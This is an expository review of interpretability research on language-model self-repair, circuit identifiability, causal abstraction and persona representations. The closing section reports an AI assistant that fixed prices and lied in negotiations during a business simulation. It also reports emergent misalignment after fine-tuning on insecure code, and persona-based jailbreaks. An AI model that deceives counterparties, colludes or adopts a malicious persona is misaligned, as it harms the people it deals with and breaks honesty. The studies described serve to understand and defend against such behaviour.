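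Other heads had made up for the loss. The researchers found these eight backup name movers by disabling the name movers, repeating their path patching, and picking out the heads that now contributed most to the right answer. In the intact model, four of the eight resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and the remaining two mostly copied "John".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the removal lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

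### Self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 32-layer model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's most likely next token. For each layer, they compared its output's direct effect on that logit with the total effect of replacing that output with values from 15 other prompts.

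They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that use its output. For most layers and prompts it was smaller. To find out why, they measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation, and added up the changes in the layers after the ablated one:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

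In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. In the intact model, late MLP layers lowered the logit of the most likely token, an effect the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect predicted compensation best at layer 23, where a regression on it explained 92% of the variation. Nearly all of the compensation there came from weaker erasure, but attention contributed more after ablations of earlier layers.

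Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model also compensates for removed parts, and it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

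### Two networks with a total effect of zero

A component can have no total effect because later parts cancel its output or because they replace it. McGrath and colleagues illustrate both with one equation:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is a component that normally equals $u$, and $f$ is a later component. For erasure, $f = -x$. For self-repair, $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, and otherwise $f = u$. With an input of 4, the two networks behave as follows:

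| Network | Run | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Intact | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Erasure | $x$ set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | Intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Self-repair | $x$ set to 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both networks, even though $x$ supplied the entire output in the self-repair network and its contribution was cancelled in the erasure network. The direct effect is also the same, since removing $x$ while holding $f$ at its original value lowers $y$ by 4 in both. The networks differ in the intact run, where $f$ is −4 in the erasure network and 0 in the self-repair network. A researcher therefore has to check whether later parts were already counteracting the component before its removal.

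### What makes up the loss?

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models. It was incomplete on average but varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes it more than made up for the head's lost contribution.

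Some of it required no response from any head or MLP layer. The final rescaling step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the stream counts for more. If no other component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

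Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone restores 0.19 of the 0.5 lost. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

They traced another part of the recovery to small sets of neurons that had been erasing the head's output and erased less of it once the head was gone. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

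Other heads can also take over because they do the same job and respond to the same cue. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. The backups also sometimes copy names in ordinary text without any intervention.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that nothing switches on at all. In the equation above, $f = u - x$ would give the same values as the self-repair network in both rows of the table. The two functions differ only in between. With $x$ at 2, McGrath and colleagues' function gives 4 and this one gives 2. A complete removal can't tell a switch from a gradual response, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal by degrees. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and fitted a straight line to each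 later component's contribution:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The signal strength $\lambda$ is 1 in the ordinary run, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it matches the opposite statement. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the component contributes more to the right answer as the signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested fitted the pattern, all with negative slopes.

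This is good evidence that much compensation is an ordinary dependence that removal exposes. It doesn't show that all compensation works this way, because the researchers tested the four larger models on only one task and selected components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, so the mix of causes seems to depend on the task and the parts studied.

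Compensation also depends on which part is removed, not just on how much the removal disrupts the network. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, doing about as much damage as removing the name movers, the known backup heads did not stand out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in a vision model also depends on what is removed.

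### Does repair grow with the model?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models repaired themselves less well on the name task, although one might expect them to have more spare capacity. They tested six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In each model, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the test while holding certain later heads at their original outputs, first the main backups and then also the suppressors, which normally lower the logit of the name about to be predicted. The table shows the results for three of the six models, in logits.

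| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppressors held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better after losing the heads, while about two thirds of the damage remained in the largest. One reason is that the suppressors in the smallest model normally subtract about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so they can offset more of the loss by subtracting less. The backups in the 12B model still helped, since holding them fixed raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88.

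Model size can't be the only factor, because Pythia-6.9B repaired about a third of the loss in this experiment, while the similarly sized Chinchilla model restored 70% in the factual one. The experiments also differed in task and in whether they removed heads or entire layers.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Courts often decide whether an act caused an injury by asking whether the injury would have happened without the act. Ablation applies this but-for test to a component, and the test fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause.

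Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either alone would have broken it, the outcome is overdetermined. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been, Suzy's throw preempts Billy's. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so by the but-for test, she didn't break it.

Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption because the active name movers keep the backups from having much effect. The label fits imperfectly, since the backups contributed 0.57 logits with nothing removed. In 2024 he knew of no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components usually add together.

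McGrath and colleagues suggest turning to theories of actual causation, which ask what caused an outcome on a particular occasion. The best-known definition comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In the version that Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposed, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. $X = x$ and the outcome both occurred.
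2. The outcome would not have occurred if $X$ had taken some other value while a chosen set of other variables, $W$, kept the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

The but-for test is the special case in which $W$ is empty. A network with three variables shows what allowing a non-empty $W$ adds. $M$ is 1 if the main head writes the answer, $B$ is 1 if the backup writes it, and $Y$ is 1 if the model outputs it. The backup writes the answer only when the main head doesn't, and either one writing it is enough to make $Y = 1$.

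| | $M$ | $B$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disable $M$ and let $B$ respond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disable $M$ and hold $B$ at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is an ordinary ablation, which shows no effect. The third row meets condition 2 with $B$ held fixed, so the main head's writing is an actual cause of the answer. The backup head never wrote, so its writing can't be an actual cause.

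If both heads had written the answer independently, changing $M$ while holding $B$ at its actual value of 1 would leave $Y$ at 1. Removing the answer would require changing both heads, so the definition would treat the pair as the cause and each head as part of it.

These verdicts depend on which variables the researcher includes. Halpern points out that a model treats Suzy and Billy alike if it records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, so he adds variables for whose rock hit. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) makes the general point that something can be a cause in one model of a situation but not in another. For example, the but-for test would work if a researcher treated the main and backup heads as a single component.

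The definition also doesn't distinguish erasure from self-repair. In the erasure network, $y$ is 0, but removing $x$ while holding $f$ at −4 would change $y$ to −4. So $x$ counts as an actual cause of $y = 0$, even though later processing cancelled everything $x$ supplied.

### Which measurements help?

Measuring direct effects in the intact network identifies the name movers whether or not backups exist, because it excludes any response from later parts. But it misses components that act only through others, such as the heads that detect the repeated "John". A large direct effect may also come from a signal that later parts cancel, as in the erasure network.

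Joint ablation can reveal the backups. Gong and colleagues ablated each head once with the name movers present and once with them removed, then ranked heads by how much the effect grew. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. They also proved that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model. When they do, no score based on those measurements can tell them apart.

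The method needs a set of main components to start from. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 sets of three, and larger models have far too many combinations to test. Across four groups of heads, the ranking also agreed only weakly with how much repair each head performed (average rank correlation 0.12).

Failing to find a backup circuit is only weak evidence that none exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit that four models used to tell living things from objects, then searched for a replacement. It found no strong, compact backup, which supports the view that the original was not one of many equivalent circuits. But the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

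Freezing later parts at their original outputs measures how much of the loss they repair (the third row of the table for $M$ and $B$), but researchers must choose what to freeze. If they freeze too little, other parts can still respond and add to the loss. In Pythia-2.8B, holding the backups and suppressors fixed produced a fall of 1.77 logits, twice the direct contribution removed, so the parts left free must have added to the loss. If researchers freeze everything else, they measure only the direct effect and miss whatever the component does through later parts. Freezing can also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

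## Can different explanations pass the same tests?

Even after a researcher has run every control, frozen the right backup components and found a circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour, a different circuit may reproduce it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value is consistent with the available evidence. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea to interpretability by grouping explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish into an equivalence class. A question about the network is identifiable if its answer is the same under every explanation in the class.

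### Two circuits in one small network

Suppose a network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when they differ, a function called XOR. It has four hidden units, named here after what makes them active. The network adds "Either", "Only first" and "Only second", subtracts "Both", and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| Inputs | Either | Both | Only first | Only second | Either − Both | Only first + Only second | Total |
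|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher sets all units outside it to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. Of the 15 possible sets of units, six pass on all four inputs. Two of these are "Either, Both" and "Only first, Only second", which use different algorithms. The first checks whether at least one input is on, but not both, and the second checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. Preferring the simpler circuit doesn't decide between them, because each has two units.

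The network computes XOR under all six explanations, so this test identifies the function but not whether the network relies on checking that both inputs are on. A finer test would compare totals instead of outputs. Only the full set of four units would pass it, since each smaller circuit supplies just part of the 2 points on at least one input. The equivalence class therefore depends on the tests as well as on the network.

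### Counting explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits that gave the right answers on their own, then for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. In the second, they started from two possible algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' variables when activations were swapped between runs.

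| What they counted in this network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Consistent ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons, on average | 535.8 |
| Perfect placements of the two algorithms | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements, and 56 formulas for XOR would have been short enough to test. When the researchers trained more networks and widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

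These counts probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, because they treat two circuits that differ by a single connection as separate. Running a circuit alone is also equivalent to zero ablation, which is a crude way to remove the rest of a network. But neither problem explains why two different algorithms both fit perfectly.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternatives. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

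### Matching a network to an algorithm

The search for placements relied on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The researcher writes down an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ with named variables and a map $\tau$ that translates states of the network $\mathcal{N}$ into values of those variables. A second map, $\omega$, pairs each intervention $i$ on the network with an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if, for every such intervention,

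$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task used to study reasoning in children and animals. The input is a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and the correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has variables $S$ for whether the shapes match and $F$ for whether the faces match, and outputs "yes" if $S$ and $F$ are equal.

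Suppose a network has two neurons whose values are equal exactly when the shapes match. The map $\tau$ sets $S$ to "match" when these values are equal. To test the map, a researcher runs the network on different shapes and matching faces, and the network answers "no". The researcher then copies in the two neurons' values from a run with matching shapes. This should change the answer to "yes", because the algorithm's answer changes to "yes" when $S$ is changed to "match".

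When a variable is spread over many neurons, DAS applies a reversible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations and makes the swap in the resulting coordinates. The original method allows only rotations as alignment maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can be suitable even for one network and one algorithm.

The choice of coordinates can change which algorithm a network appears to follow. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes $S$ and the final answer directly from the inputs, without ever computing $F$. But the faces match exactly when $S$ and the answer agree, so a reversible relabelling turns those two values into $S$ and $F$. Under the new labels, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that compares $S$ with $F$. The relabelling also makes some interventions complicated.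 To change $S$ without changing $F$, a researcher has to replace both the value of $S$ and the way the circuit computes its answer.

### Flexible maps fit almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

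1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each activation identifies the input that produced it, so the map can look up the value the algorithm would give each variable on that input. The third means that, after a swap, the map can supply an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map itself can therefore carry out the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can learn to turn "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris".

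The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, though in experiments training often did. On a version of the matching task, rotations fitted the algorithm much worse in a small network's third layer than in its earlier ones, which seemed to show where the variables were. With flexible maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated their location.

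The researchers also tested the name task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. In the largest model, interchange accuracy with rotations tracked the model's own ability much more closely as training progressed. For one algorithm for the matching task, accuracy was around 50% with every map they tried, and they suspect that their flexible maps weren't powerful enough.

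### Is it enough to restrict the map?

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant information linearly, but they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a map can pass a test by joining two directions that the model doesn't connect. Activations along one direction separate the prompts by some property, while changes along the other control an output. Joining them turns a difference in the property into a change in the output. Unlike in the subspace illusion, neither direction has to be dormant or disconnected. The researchers prove that a reversible linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the prompts are separated well enough. A rotation can also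 do it under stricter conditions.

To demonstrate this, they invented a rule that English doesn't have: masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". On Pythia-1B, they trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. On new prompts, swapping the supposed gender variable strongly shifted the model between singular and plural verbs, although the model doesn't choose verbs by gender.

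Their other example is a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Adding 27 and 64 by hand requires carrying a 1, whereas adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If Llama 3.1 8B has a "carry" variable, copying its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that worked well. Removing the two dimensions it used lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them, unless other parts compensated for the loss.

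Restricting the map to rotations reduced the problem in these two experiments. Plotting the activations in the map's coordinates provides another check. For real agreement between a singular or plural subject and its verb, the prompts' activations already lay in the regions that produce the matching verb. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

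### Testing the explanation on new cases

In a different reply to the theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense under any map, because the map provides a way to control the network. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on untested inputs, and there is little reason to expect an arbitrary map to do this. For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing $S$ and $F$, the child should also be able to solve it when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was too general.

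Testing maps on new examples lets researchers reject some of them. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a flexible map on names that were not in its training data, its interchange accuracy was low, so the map gave less control in practice than the theorem implies. But the parasite features worked on held-out prompts, so new examples of the same kind are not enough. Researchers need cases where rival explanations lead to different predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

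### More precise scores

None of this ambiguity comes from having too few runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides statistical guarantees for intervention tests, which solve a different problem. Researchers often watch a score as it accumulates and stop when it looks good, and ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for that. For scores between 0 and 1, if a researcher fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance, the average is within

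$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 2,000 runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.030. If the researcher may check after every run and stop at any time, a simple guarantee widens it to 0.070. Asiaee's preferred method takes advantage of the low variation in the scores and narrows it to about 0.005.

The table gives results for denoising sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name task.

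| Heads restored | Recovered fraction | Runs needed to certify at least 0.90 | Runs needed to certify at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

All five circuits pass both thresholds. The smallest consists of the name movers, which only copy a name that other heads cause them to attend to. So a certificate can be correct about the score without showing where the signal began.

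It also applies only to the chosen interventions. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits, keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. This version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped between runs, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Asiaee says the method addresses estimation but leaves identification unsolved.

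### What should papers disclose?

Two position papers from 2026 recommend that researchers state what their experiments can and can't settle. Joshi and colleagues want each claim to specify the quantity that would answer the question, the interventions used to measure it, and the equivalence class of explanations that remains. For a patch at "in" in the Eiffel Tower prompt, the quantity might be the average change in the logit difference over a set of landmark pairs, and the interventions would be swaps of the residual stream between paired prompts. The equivalence class would include the explanation that the model derives the city at "in" and the explanation that it derives the city earlier and copies it there.

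The task determines how much ambiguity is acceptable. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of dimensions for a concept, whereas editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from everything else. The data can also create ambiguity. If sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, no analysis of those examples alone can separate them.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on the conditions under which a result supports a causal claim. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the patch doesn't open a pathway the model normally leaves unused, and a large effect can't confirm this. They want papers to do five things:

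1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Economists already expect something similar of causal claims.

To show the need for this, Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needed, and three more did so in part. When the review was extended to 30 papers, the coders again found no dedicated section, and 19 to 26 papers relied on scores in this way, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements.

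The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. For the other 30, two coders saw only the abstract and details such as the title and venue. An abstract would rarely show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 means very little. The coders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it relied on a score instead. The ten papers are better evidence because the coder searched their main text, but a paper without a section on assumptions may still reflect careful thought.

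The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A stronger objection, which Lin and Liu acknowledge, is that such sections could become boilerplate. They propose that reviewers look for substantive assumptions and ways to refute them.

### When is one working explanation enough?

Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* favours judging methods by their success on measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it gives people the predictions or control they want. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results.

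Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. It may not carry over if several internal explanations fit the stand-in task but differ on the real task. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed.

The pragmatic reply works when all the remaining explanations have the same implications for the intended use. Each circuit in the XOR network correctly predicts the output on all four inputs, so someone who needs only that prediction can use either one. Someone who wants to stop the network from computing XOR needs to know more, because removing "Either" and "Both" leaves every answer unchanged. Similarly, a company that finds a circuit that explains a dangerous ability can't conclude that disabling it will remove the ability, since another circuit may be able to do the same job.

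## Can activations show whether an AI assistant's character is the source of its conduct?

Rival explanations of an AI assistant's pursuit of goals can also fit the same evidence. *The Persona Selection Model*, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) wrote for Anthropic, describes a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The researchers ask whether such behaviour originates in the character the assistant presents or elsewhere in the network.

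### The persona selection model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text of all kinds. To continue a story or a forum discussion well, it has to model the people in it. Marks and colleagues call these modelled characters personas. Developers then train the model further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". According to the persona selection model, this post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the resulting AI assistant behaves.

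The theory accounts for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts saying it wants to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The broad misalignment doesn't appear if the training prompts ask for insecure code.

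The theory could explain all this even if the Assistant is not the only source of goals. Marks and colleagues compare several views of what other sources there might be.

| View | What pursues goals | What the Assistant is |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters; the network simulates them and has no aims of its own | A person inside a simulation |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses which of them to present | One of several characters it can choose |
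| Actor | Another human-like character, who plays the Assistant and may distort the part | A role |
| Masked shoggoth (named after an alien creature) | The network itself, whose aims may be nothing like a person's | A mask that the network could drop |

They also consider a view on which the network simulates a whole story, whose plot might call for a helpful Assistant to become corrupt. If the operating system view is right, developers can make the product safe by giving the Assistant safe intentions, but that might not be enough on the other views.

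### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. They fine-tuned copies on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer, using pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

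1. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers.
2. Take the top 1,000 and steer the original GPT-4o with each.
3. Keep the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a persona. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers appeared only when about 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and about 75% for code.

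The search kept the features that steered best, so their strong steering effect is partly due to selection. It is more impressive that the same features worked across several fine-tuned copies. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report similar results in four open-weight models, where steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million pretraining documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This is evidence about where a model learned the character, but it doesn't show what activates it in a given conversation.

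Removing a persona signal tests whether a model's misbehaviour depends on it. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) derived a direction in Qwen2.5 models from the difference between activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Removing this direction from a model trained on harmful advice cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, so the misbehaviour depended partly on it. The remaining half or so could come from other persona directions, from later layers that compensate for the removal, or from causes unrelated to personas.

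Some evidence supports the idea of other persona directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace (2026)* cites earlier work in which penalising a trait's direction during training led the model to represent the trait along different directions. Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from the misaligned direction while it trained on bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from about 24% to about 50%. Random directions of matched size caused no increase.

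### Persona vectors

A simpler method starts from a trait that the researcher names. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe how Chen and colleagues did this in 2025. Five system prompts tell the model to show a trait, such as evil, and five matching prompts tell it not to. The model answers 20 questions under each, which gives 200 responses. The persona vector at layer $l$ is the difference between the two average activations:

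$$v_l = \overline{h}_l(\text{trait}) - \overline{h}_l(\text{neutral})$$

Chen and colleagues mainly studied evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the models along a vector for each trait strengthened or suppressed that trait. The vectors were derived from prompting, but they also predicted how fine-tuning would change a model's personality. Marks and colleagues take this overlap between prompting and training as a sign that fine-tuning selects among existing characters.

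*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) calls persona vectors "gateway features". Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model evil views on medicine, politics and dinner guests, so the capacity to produce those views must already be in the weights, and the persona vector gives access to it. They add that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones, as one would expect if the vector were an early switch. A vector that only relayed a signal would show the same pattern, because the signal has to arrive before later layers can use it.

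A probe for how much a model likes a task normally gives a high reading for creative writing and a low one for writing a phishing email. When the model adopts an evil persona, the same probe gives a high reading for phishing. The preferences it detects therefore belong to the current character, which is weak evidence against the model having a fixed set of preferences underneath all its characters. But the probe might miss preferences that the network represents in another way.

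### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. They generated 1,200 responses per role and averaged the activations. Between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among roles. The main dimension ran from fantastical characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, and the model's default Assistant sat close to one end. They defined the assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles.

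Steering away from the Assistant made the models likelier to claim a human name or a birthplace. To prevent drift in that direction, the researchers used activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed along it. If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation's value along the axis is 2, capping adds $3v$. Values above 5 don't change. Capping several layers at once cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability.

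The axis seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to two pretrained models, the models more often continued "My job is to" in the voice of a therapist or consultant. But they acknowledge that some aspects of the Assistant may be in the weights without appearing in activations. In ordinary chats, their persona dimensions accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects the topic and wording of the response, but it could also include a goal that belongs to no character.

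### Three heads in one layer

Izawa and colleagues come closest to naming a place where persona begins. They extracted persona vectors for six traits before and after every attention and MLP layer. In Qwen2.5-7B the vector's direction turned sharply after attention layer 20 and then stayed nearly constant, and in Llama-3.1-8B the same happened after layer 14. To find the heads responsible, they scored each head $i$ in that layer by how far its output pointed the same way as the layer's combined attention output:

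$$s_i = \langle v_i,\ v_{\text{attention}} \rangle$$

$v_i$ is the head's contribution to the persona vector, and $v_{\text{attention}}$ is the whole attention layer's contribution. Three heads in each model scored highly for every trait. Steering only those three gave the best balance between trait strength and text coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

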